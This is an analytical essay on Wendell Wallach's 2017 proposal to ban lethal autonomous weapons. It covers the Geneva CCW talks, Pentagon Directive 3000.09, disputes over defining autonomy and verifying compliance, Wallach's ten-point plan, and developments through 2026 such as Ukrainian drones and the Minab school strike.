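# Wendell Wallach's 2017 Essay on Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons

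## The essay, its author and the Geneva talks it addressed

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether to ban or restrict them. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who spent much of his career at Yale, proposes how governments might reach a ban. He published it as a Viewpoint, or opinion piece, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, so he was writing more for computer scientists than for diplomats.

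Wallach argues that a ban fits badly into the usual models of arms control, but that governments can still reach one if they begin with a moral principle and leave the exact definition of the weapon for later. He starts with the obstacles and lists ten steps to overcome them. He then gives two arguments for prohibition. The first is that complex machines sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted, and the danger grows with the power of the munitions they carry. The second is that a machine that picks its own human targets is *mala in se*, or evil in itself, whatever the results. He concedes at the end that states would break the ban, probably more often than they break the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but he still thinks it worth having because it would mark the weapons as unacceptable and slow an arms race.

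### Law, loops and "meaningful human control"

States have codified international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of armed conflict, in the Geneva Conventions and their additional protocols. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. Wallach writes that for any state bound by the laws of war, a violation of IHL "must trump utilitarian calculations". Supporters of a ban have therefore tried to show that autonomous weapons pose a special problem for IHL, while opponents have tried to keep them from becoming a special case.

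Military writers describe a person's role by their position relative to the "loop" of choosing and attacking a target. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only what that person has approved. A person on the loop watches and can stop an attack that the system starts. When people are out of the loop, nobody needs to act after activation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates with full autonomy. Wallach traces "on the loop" to a US Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft covering 2009 to 2047, in which the Air Force expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop. He distrusted that shift early, and Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* reports his view that a person with a veto is unlikely to keep up with the machine's speed.

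Much of the argument in Geneva was about another phrase, "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. The group promoted it to governments from 2013. By the time Wallach wrote, nearly all the states in the talks had adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it required. Some meant that a commander must give an order before the weapon is sent out, and others that a person must be engaged at the moment of killing. French diplomats thought the idea contradicted itself because a weapon under meaningful human control would not be autonomous, according to Jeangène Vilmer's *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016).

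The Americans had a different complaint. In the US delegation's opening statement that year, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) noted that many delegations found the term subjective. He added that the relationship between people and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, well beyond the moment of engaging a target. He preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which came from a Pentagon policy that Wallach had by then been criticising for three years.

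### A proposal for the president

Wallach had founded and run two computer consulting companies, and from 2005 he chaired the technology and ethics group at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. The Carnegie Council's biographical page, *Wendell Wallach*, also lists a later fellowship there, during which he co-directed an initiative on artificial intelligence and equality. His best-known book, *Moral Machines* (2009), written with the philosopher Colin Allen, is about how computers might make moral decisions, which made his later opposition to autonomous weapons striking. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on these weapons, had drawn him into the subject in 2010 by inviting him to a workshop in Berlin. When he came out against the weapons in 2013, the committee celebrated with a notice titled *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high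 ground on autonomous weapons*.

In February 2012 Wallach began circulating a draft order for the US president to sign. He told Yale Scientific that the idea came to him while he was changing planes at Reagan Airport and looking over at the Capitol. The order would have declared that letting machines decide to kill violates existing international humanitarian law. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to negotiate a treaty if the prohibition is already law. Wallach also had a tactical reason, since he thought the United States was unlikely to join any campaign in which it had no early say. Several former generals backed him. He nevertheless called the proposal "small potatoes" compared with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in 2013.

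The Pentagon issued a policy of its own instead. On 21 November 2012 Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). (A footnote in Wallach's essay misnumbers it 2000.09.) Under its central rule, designers must build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. The rest is mostly a set of gates. Three kinds of weapon go through ordinary approval:

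- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they do not select humans as targets;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment.

Any other weapon needs the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive all of this senior review except the legal part. The directive therefore makes fully autonomous weapons harder to get approved, but does not forbid them.

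Wallach (2013) replied in January with *Terminating the Terminator*, in which he interpreted the Pentagon's directive as an attempt to calm the public and head off outside regulation. His main objection, though, applied even if the Pentagon was acting in good faith. He argued that even if American commanders kept firm control of their weapons, there was no reason to assume that other countries or armed groups would do the same, and American development might only encourage an arms race. He repeated this point in the 2017 essay.

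Wallach wrote that the Pentagon should have declared a five-year moratorium on deployment. He acknowledged that this would sacrifice little and achieve little, since nobody expected weapons capable of precise targeting within five years and a pause was unlikely to reassure other countries. The presidential order was still his first step, and he now hoped NATO would soon follow. Beyond that, he wanted an international principle that machines should not make decisions harmful to humans. He described this as "something less than the absolute ban" that Human Rights Watch had called for two months before.

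No president signed the order. Wallach was still asking for it in 2017, as the third of his ten points, but he had by then widened it into a petition to the leaders of all states. American diplomats in Geneva took the opposite view of the law, saying that IHL does not prohibit autonomy and that autonomy could in many instances improve respect for IHL. A president who signed Wallach's text would have had to reverse that position. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports, US policy did not prohibit the development or use of autonomous weapons, and the government did not support a ban.

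The directive has lasted much better. The Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* and kept the central phrase. The new version set up a working group on autonomous weapons, tied the use of AI in weapons to the department's ethical principles, and added supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles to those exempt from senior review. It grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that it placed no major new limits on development. "Appropriate" still deliberately had no fixed meaning. In a 2018 white paper, the US government had called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

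On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about adopting military AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. Bondar and Mande point out in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when the legal journal Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

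Congress, meanwhile, was considering whether to write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that would do this and would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the bill on 10 June. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

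Trump's memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's policy on AI in national security. The presidential order Wallach first proposed had the same weakness, because a later president could have revoked it just as easily.

### Geneva, 2014 to 2016

The international talks took place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. In 2016 it had 123 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The forum's main attraction is that it includes the states most able to build autonomous weapons. But those states can also block any proposal, because the parties decide by consensus. Jeangène Vilmer, who took part in the 2016 meeting, reported that campaigners had lost patience with states they suspected of using the consensus rule to drag out the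 talks.

In May 2014, 87 states attended the first informal meeting of experts, which France had proposed, and 90 attended the second in April 2015. Wallach spoke at the third, which the German ambassador Michael Biontino chaired on 11–15 April 2016. Wareham (2016) counted 94 states there in *Report on Activities*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' record of the week. Wallach gives the same figure, while Jeangène Vilmer gives 95. Most delegations agreed that autonomous weapons did not exist yet, but they disagreed about whether they had to define them before going further. China's delegates insisted on defining autonomy first, while Canada's saw no use in debating the word out of context. The United States and the campaign had rival phrases for human control, and Biontino moved the discussion past them with a new one, "appropriate human involvement".

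At the end of the week the states agreed on a recommendation that the treaty's review conference that December might set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which would turn the informal talks into a formal process. Wallach presents this as the next step towards a concrete proposal on which member states "could vote". That was too hopeful, because under the consensus rule a single determined objector can stop a proposal that every other state supports. The group would also only explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options", a mandate Wareham called unambitious.

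The number of states backing a preemptive ban, one adopted before a weapon is in wide use, grew from 14 in April 2016 to 19 by the end of the year. Pakistan had been the first to call for one, and the April list also included Cuba, Egypt and the Holy See. Jeangène Vilmer, who opposed a ban, remarked that none of the 14 could build the weapons alone, then or in the foreseeable future.

Wallach writes that the large military powers, "notably the U.S.", had said publicly that they would support a ban if that was the will of the member states, while behind the scenes they expressed a "serious disinclination" to embrace one. In Geneva that April, however, they were openly reluctant. In the American opening statement, Meier did not offer to support a ban if the member states wanted one. He told delegates that the Pentagon's directive neither encourages nor prohibits autonomous weapons, and he proposed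 that the talks produce a non-binding document on how states should review new weapons. Russia let it be known that it wanted only discussion and might withdraw if the process became too formal. American diplomats may have been more supportive on other occasions, and Wallach may well have heard them.

Wallach himself testified on 12 April. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) spoke about how hard it is to predict what complex machines will do. He left most of the ethics aside because the meetings had already covered ethical and legal challenges for two years. He ended by calling for "a broad prohibition", perhaps with a few exceptions. Much of the testimony reappears in the essay, in places word for word.

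In 2015, *Communications of the ACM* published an exchange about whether to ban the weapons. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch wanted a preemptive ban, and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin answered him. Wallach cites Arkin for the view that future machines may behave more morally than soldiers. Wallach describes the debate so far as a succession of arguments and counterarguments but does not try to settle it. He says a full review is outside his scope and turns to how a ban might come about.

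In the essay, Wallach calls himself a long-time supporter of a ban, which is slightly at odds with his "something less" of 2013. He had become more willing to call his goal a ban, but the substance of his position had changed less. His earlier principle covered any machine decision that harms a human, including the use of non-lethal force, while the later one covers only decisions about life and death. The ban he backs in 2017 also has exceptions for missile defences already in service and possibly for other uses later. By then he was focusing more on the treaty talks than on the White House.

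## Why autonomous weapons resist ordinary arms control

Most arms control treaties limit an object. Negotiators define it, cap its numbers or range, and arrange inspections. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach lists five reasons autonomous weapons do not fit this pattern. Most of them arise because autonomy is a way a machine behaves, and behavior is much harder to count or inspect than the machine itself.

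### The obstacles

The first obstacle is moral. Many people think an army is right, and perhaps obliged, to send a machine in place of a soldier who might die. Wallach agrees that sparing soldiers is good, but he adds that a government that expects to lose no troops will find it easier to start a war. Ukraine's experience supports the case for sparing soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that an outnumbered army increasingly holds with machines. Ukraine did not start the war, so its experience doesn't test whether these machines make it easier for governments to start one.

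Wallach's point here applies to all unmanned weapons, not just autonomous ones, because a remotely piloted drone spares soldiers and lowers the barrier to war just as much as one that picks its own targets. A defence of autonomy needs a further argument, for example that one operator can run many autonomous drones at once, or that they stay useful when the enemy jams their radio link.

It is also unclear what a treaty would ban. Negotiators have traditionally limited the range and payload of weapon systems and where weapon platforms may be stationed. Nuclear agreements have done both. An armed robot could count as a system or a platform, and autonomy itself has no range, payload or location to limit. A ban on the vehicle would also cover remotely controlled versions, and a ban on the munition would cover something that armies already fire in other ways.

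Inspection is also difficult. Wallach writes that a lethal and a non-lethal robot may differ by a few lines of code or a switch, which an army could remove before an inspection or add afterwards. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in ICRAC, had already raised the same problem for remotely controlled weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They pointed out that some of these weapons may already find, track and rank targets and then wait for a "go" signal, so making them fully autonomous might take no more than a software switch.

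States regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although none has compliance measures. Campaigners often cite the laser and landmine bans as models. Wallach thinks such bans can rely on outside groups to expose violations because the weapons were fairly easy to define and their use is easy to prove afterwards. Autonomy, by contrast, is "a feature set" that an army can add to many weapons, if not all, and the damage from a strike does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

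### Cheap parts and cheap drones

The last obstacle, Wallach argues, is that people can build autonomous weapons fairly easily from civilian technology, so nobody can effectively stop them from spreading, including to armed groups. This was mostly a prediction in 2017, but by 2026 the war in Ukraine had made part of it look very accurate.

Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes the Vyriy 15, a Ukrainian attack drone that costs less than an iPhone. AI software steers the last stretch of its flight, and it reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away. The Hornet, a longer-range drone, costs about $5,000. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, a California company founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) ranks the company among the key players in the AI transformation of the Ukrainian front.

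The war in Ukraine is also producing drone footage that isn't sold on the civilian market. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of it, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. If good targeting depends on such footage, whoever holds it has some control over the spread of autonomous weapons, at least until somebody leaks or sells a trained model.

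However, a drone with terminal guidance does not necessarily choose its target, and may only be following a vehicle that its operator has already picked. Karmi (2026), in an Arabic report on American AI for cheap Ukrainian drones, wrote that until August 2026 Ukrainian forces still relied mainly on people to steer drones by hand, except for medium- and long-range drones such as the Hornet. A month later, the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) described AI that helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise treats full autonomy as where the race is heading.

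Cheap guidance has spread widely, but cheap target selection less so. The remaining gap is largely in software, which Wallach thought nobody could police. His worry about armed groups also remains relevant. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, warned in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that such groups might acquire or modify autonomous weapons built to attack people.

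### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Negotiators have to define autonomous weapons before they can ban them, and in 2016 the two sides were far apart. Wallach reports that the British delegation reserved "autonomy" for machines with nearly human abilities and called everything less advanced merely automated. (He admits in a footnote that the description of these abilities is his summary, not the delegates' wording.) The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used a much less demanding definition, which counted a machine as autonomous if it could perform a task without immediate human intervention. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) records that the campaign called at its launch for a ban on robots that choose and fire on targets "without any human intervention".

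Each definition suits the side that proposed it. A ban based on the British definition would cover no existing weapon, and a government could sign it and still build almost anything. The campaign's definition could extend a ban to weapons that many navies depend on, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. It finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement.

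The British still held their position in 2018. Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that they said the Phalanx could detect a target from parameters its controller set, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. That is a strained reading of "select", because if several missiles arrive at once, something has to determine which to shoot first.

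### The robot and the hospital

Wallach uses an example to show that a low bar also causes problems. An army loads explosives onto a Big Dog, a walking robot made by Boston Dynamics, and sends it by GPS to an enemy outpost, where it will explode. Before it arrives, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot cannot detect this, so it explodes there anyway. Under a strong definition of meaningful human control, somebody would have to inspect the site at the last minute. Wallach calls the robot a "dumb" autonomous weapon and suggests that people should perhaps fear it as much as any intelligent machine of the future.

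A cruise missile does almost the same thing. A person chooses the coordinates, the missile flies there, and the people who launched it can do little or nothing to change where it lands. If the outpost became a hospital during the flight, the missile would still hit it. A rule that requires a human check just before impact therefore covers both weapons, and a campaign against killer robots becomes a campaign against missiles that the major powers already own in large numbers.

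A rule based on travel time would not reliably separate the robot from the missile. Although the robot is slower, a missile on a long flight could travel for longer than a robot on a short walk. Travel time also has little to do with autonomy. Wallach concludes that states will demand a definition that separates autonomous weapons from the weapons they already have.

The laws of war cover part of the hospital case. Sari explains that attackers who send a weapon at a specific target must do everything feasible before launch to verify that the target is a military objective. The robot's owners may have done this in good faith and still killed the patients. The ICRC worries about a similar case, in which a civilian bus carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. It wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships,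 because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. This limit would help with the bus, but it would help with the hospital only if a treaty counted Wallach's robot as an autonomous weapon.

### The wording of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report that includes a "characterization" of autonomous weapons, a more cautious word for a definition. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states backed the text. The wording was still unsettled the day before the adoption, when the Dutch chair asked delegates to leave the paragraph alone because it "might also still change", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

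The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses the result in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 defines an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "without intervention by a human being operating the system" and "in a way that results in loss of life".

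The campaigners prevailed in the old dispute. The sentence doesn't mention human-like reasoning or advanced AI, yet the British delegation "warmly welcomes" the report in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The word "combination" also avoids the need to separate weapons from platforms, because it covers the munition, the vehicle and the software together.

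That solution may make the definition too broad. The June draft required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the new wording means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors and launchers the parts that work together can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, "capable" widens the definition further, to equipment that could contribute to an autonomous attack. It may also cover a remotely controlled drone whose autonomous mode is switched off. This would keep an army from evading the definition by switching that mode off, but it would also bring in a great many ordinary drones.

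The phrase about loss of life may narrow the definition. It was absent from the June wording, and the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December had stated that a weapon still counts when it is used only to damage objects. The effect depends largely on whether "capable" applies to the whole phrase. If it does, a drone built to destroy radars still counts, because it could kill the radar crew.

The sentence draws the line that Wallach said states would demand, at least for cruise missiles. Sari notes that a missile that flies to fixed coordinates cannot select a target, so the sentence does not cover it. The June draft had made a similar exclusion explicit, for any attack in which people determine the specific target or group of targets. But Wallach's robot also travels, in effect, to fixed coordinates, so it is excluded for the same reason, and the wording that exempts the missile leaves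 the hospital unprotected.

Drawing the line at target selection does not separate new weapons from existing ones. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on any match. It selects its targets in a full sense, so it seems to be covered. The Phalanx probably is too, unless a government revives the British argument about what "select" means, and Sari finds no authoritative account of that word. Target selection is still a more useful criterion than a weapon's age. The danger in Wallach's example comes from the time between decision and explosion. Many weapons have this problem, and a treaty on autonomous weapons is an odd place to solve it.

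### Proof after the attack

A definition is of limited use if nobody can verify that states are complying with it. Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be easy to verify, because inspectors could see that most such vehicles have no room for people. A treaty that allowed remote control but banned autonomy would be harder to verify. They consider it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

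Their solution is to leave the software alone and check individual attacks after they happen. The scheme works as follows:

1. States register every remotely operated weapon with a treaty organisation. Technicians fit a sealed recorder to the operator's console and could fit another to the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because its hardware and software are public.
2. The operator and the responsible commander each have an identity code, perhaps held in a physical key without which the weapon will not work.
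3. When the operator attacks, the console saves the moments up to and including the command. The record could include what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the commands and the identity codes. The state keeps this record to itself.
4. The glass box stores only a time stamp and a "hash", a short code calculated from the record. If anybody later changes a single bit of the record, the hash no longer matches.
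5. The console sends the hash and time stamp to the box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
6. Inspectors visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the codes. A thief who stole them would learn nothing about the attacks.
7. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for its record and compares it with the stored hash.

The design is clever because it lets a state show that a person gave the order without revealing its tactics or code. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) claims only that human control may be possible to verify, while a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical to verify.

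Wallach cites the 2013 paper when he writes that such proposals would be "extremely difficult and costly to enforce", and the years since have mostly strengthened his case. Two boxes and regular inspections might be reasonable for a large reusable aircraft, but much less so for a $500 drone that destroys itself and its recorder when it hits. A hash can prove that nobody altered the record later, but not that the scene was genuine when the console recorded it, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that tying a command to a particular person is difficult. A state could also keep some drones off the register. Gubrud and Altmann reply that militarily serious autonomous weapons need large development and testing programmes, which are hard to hide. That argument is persuasive for swarms meant to attack warships, but less so for a software update to a small drone.

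Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than inspectors of autonomous weapons would. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Cold War agreement that eliminated a class of missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening them by measuring the neutrons each emitted.

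Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, stress that trained experts on either side could check such a measurement against an objective standard. They find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even a perfect method would not answer Wallach's objection, because it would describe only the software loaded on the day of the inspection.

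### Stigma when nobody can prove the offence

Wallach responds to the enforcement problem by arguing that a ban can work even when states break it. Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons despite the prohibition, but other states did not copy them. The ban gave the world grounds to condemn Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad, even though the politics of the Syrian war blocked effective follow-up. Wallach wants political, economic and sometimes military penalties to accompany the condemnation where possible.

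This argument has some merit, but the comparison favours Wallach's side. Other states may have avoided chemical weapons partly because they had little use for them. Autonomous drones are useful, most of all to a country short of soldiers and facing heavy jamming. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics, and few governments under invasion would put survival second. Wallach recognises that threatened states see advanced weapons as essential.

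The larger difficulty is proving that a weapon acted autonomously. Chemical weapons leave residues and recognisable injuries, so investigators can establish that someone used them. Wallach concedes that the great powers could easily hide whether a weapon can act autonomously, and that users will probably conceal autonomous killing. Without proof, an accused government can say that an operator approved the strike. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also shows the danger of condemning a government without good evidence, since the invaders never found the active weapons programmes they had cited.

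A case from Libya suggests that it is easier to learn what a drone can do than what it did on a given day. A UN panel reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in March 2020, and described the drones as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if this account is accurate, it does not establish that the drones carried out the whole process of choosing targets on board.

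Stigma may work better on sellers than on users. Companies want customers to know what their drones can do, so their advertising could serve as evidence. Wallach expects a ban to inhibit unrestrained commercial development and sale. To stigmatize users, critics would need evidence about attacks, like Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records. A state that had joined the scheme but could not produce the record of an attack would look guilty. Wallach judged this sort of verification too difficult and costly, but his argument from stigma depends on it more than he acknowledges.

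## The ten-point plan and the demand for real-time human approval

Wallach's plan for getting past these obstacles has ten points. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he asks supporters of a ban to:

1. agree on a moral principle, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, before trying to define autonomy;
2. insist that military personnel approve each lethal attack in real time;
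3. petition heads of state to declare that autonomous weapons already violate IHL;
4. review borderline cases, to work out when a weapon is truly autonomous and when it only carries out a commander's intention;
5. stress that some weapons will act unpredictably and that most are difficult or impossible to test adequately;
6. present cases in which nearly every state would support a ban, such as weapons that can launch nuclear warheads;
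7. accept necessary exceptions, such as missile defences already in service;
8. recognise that new technology may justify more exceptions;
9. use the unacceptable weapons to campaign for a broad ban, with a mechanism for adding exceptions later;
10. make whoever wants an exception responsible for ensuring that the weapon is controllable and its users accountable.

Most arms treaties permit whatever they do not prohibit. Wallach wants to reverse this by making autonomous weapons illegal unless states have agreed to an exception. Supporters would first seek agreement on a principle that few governments could openly reject and on cases that hardly anyone would defend, then use that agreement to win a broad ban. States would then argue about definitions as they considered each exception.

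This avoids the dispute over definitions that had held up the Geneva talks. But governments would have to accept a ban before they know which of their weapons it covers, and few defence ministries would agree to that. Much therefore depends on point 2, where Wallach explains what the principle requires in practice.

### Approval at the moment of attack

Point 2 requires "real-time authorization" from designated military personnel before a weapon kills a combatant or destroys a target that might contain both combatants and civilians. A kill order given in advance and left to the weapon to carry out does not meet this standard, nor does supervision by a human on the loop if the weapon can attack without waiting for approval.

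A weapon that always waits for approval is not autonomous in the usual sense, so Point 2 amounts to a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Wallach accepts that manufacturers would keep adding advanced features to their robots, so long as a person authorizes each lethal attack.

Governments mostly understand human control much more loosely than Wallach does. In the United Nations transcript of the GGE's final session in 2026, Canada's delegate said that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a weapon's operation. The proposal was weaker than Wallach's rule because it required only the ability to intervene, but Singapore still called it impossible to put into practice and inconsistent with the idea of autonomy.

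Even the ICRC reads existing law differently from Wallach. Its representative told the session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects, which means they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects in a particular attack. The representative said this does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. If this reading is right, point 2 needs new law, and the declarations Wallach wanted from heads of state would not be enough.

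Some forms of advance command may even fall outside the talks. Just before states adopted the GGE's report, the chair explained the phrase "specific group of targets" in the report's characterization of autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, it means a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon sent against such a formation would apparently not count as autonomous, but Wallach would still want somebody to approve each killing.

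### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues against both a ban and "meaningful human control" in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She doubts that people who must decide under time pressure have much meaningful control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. The pilots had met the equivalent of point 2, because they made the decision themselves at the moment of attack.

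Cummings would have people make the important decisions earlier. Senior officials, advised by lawyers, would certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. The manufacturer and the military would separately have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it is well protected against hacking. She would also abolish the indemnity that protects American weapons manufacturers when their products cause accidents on the battlefield.

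In 2019 this standard would have excluded many of the same weapons as a ban. Cummings thought no system that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets could meet it, and she admitted that engineers did not know how to test for such errors. She and Wallach disagree mostly about what should happen when the machines improve. She argues that armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than humans, whereas Wallach would still require a person to approve each attack.

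Her proposal also has a weakness. Certifying a target in advance gives people more time, but they can still spend it looking at the wrong information, as one of her examples shows. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. Their maps were faulty, and their review did not catch the mistake.

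### Speed, jamming and missile defence

In *Is Humanity Risking Disaster*, Wallach (2023) reports that generals at a summit in The Hague that February called autonomous weapons essential because combat was becoming too fast for even trained personnel. People also face a physical limit. Cummings notes that even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

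Wallach's main reply is to exempt the clearest case, missile defences such as the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome. These may fire on their own because their targets are unmanned. He recognises that an army could use a defensive weapon offensively, so he bases the exemption on the target. A system that can also shoot at crewed aircraft would need a person's approval before doing so.

For other weapons, Wallach counts slower combat as a benefit of his rule, but it is one only if both sides slow down. An army that waits for approval while its enemy does not is at a disadvantage, and it would have trouble proving that the enemy had cheated.

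Wallach has no comparable answer to jamming. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval, so under point 2 it must not fire. The rule might still allow terminal guidance of the kind used in Ukraine, because an operator has already picked the target. Wallach does not say how recent an approval must be, but a gap of a few seconds seems to be within the spirit of the rule. Letting a drone search for its own target after it loses its link clearly is not. This is probably the most serious military objection to point 2 today, because the rule would exclude the drones that an army under heavy jamming most wants.

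### The school in Minab

In February 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Journalists citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

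Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and said that a human makes the final decision.

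The strike is relevant to point 2, although it is not known to have been autonomous and so is not evidence of what autonomous weapons do. If a person approved it based on old information, Wallach's rule would have permitted it. He specifies who must approve an attack and when, but not what they must know, how long they must have to decide, or how easily they must be able to refuse.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each reviewer may have had much longer than that. Still, people who approve targets at such a rate depend heavily on what the system shows them, and it becomes difficult to tell whether they considered a target carefully before approving it.

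Human approval is still useful. A person with a recent image of the school might have stopped the attack, and an investigator can at least ask a person what they saw. But if the press accounts are right, the Minab strike was more like the Belgrade bombing than an attack by an autonomous weapon. A rule meant to prevent such strikes would have to cover how old the intelligence is and how much time there is to review it, as well as who gives the final command.

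### "Appears impossible"

Wallach had become much more pessimistic by 2023. In a speech in The Hague that year, he said that "Meaningful human control of AWS [autonomous weapons systems] appears impossible". In the essay that followed, he argued that control throughout a munition's life would require vast and expensive infrastructure, and that systems that learn would need almost constant testing because new inputs can change how they behave. He also repeated his warning that the weapons would spread to armed groups.

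He also imagined a commander who must act quickly to save lives and sends an autonomous drone carrying a powerful munition. The commander knows that the attack has an 87 percent chance of success, but not that it has a 1 percent chance of escalating the war. Wallach thought that if the war did escalate, probably nobody would hold the commander accountable, since the commander could point to the high odds of success and invoke national security to avoid blame.

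These arguments do not refute point 2. They are mostly about weapons that act on their own after launch, which point 2 would already prohibit using against people. If nobody can meaningfully control such weapons, that is a reason to keep the requirement that a person approve each attack.

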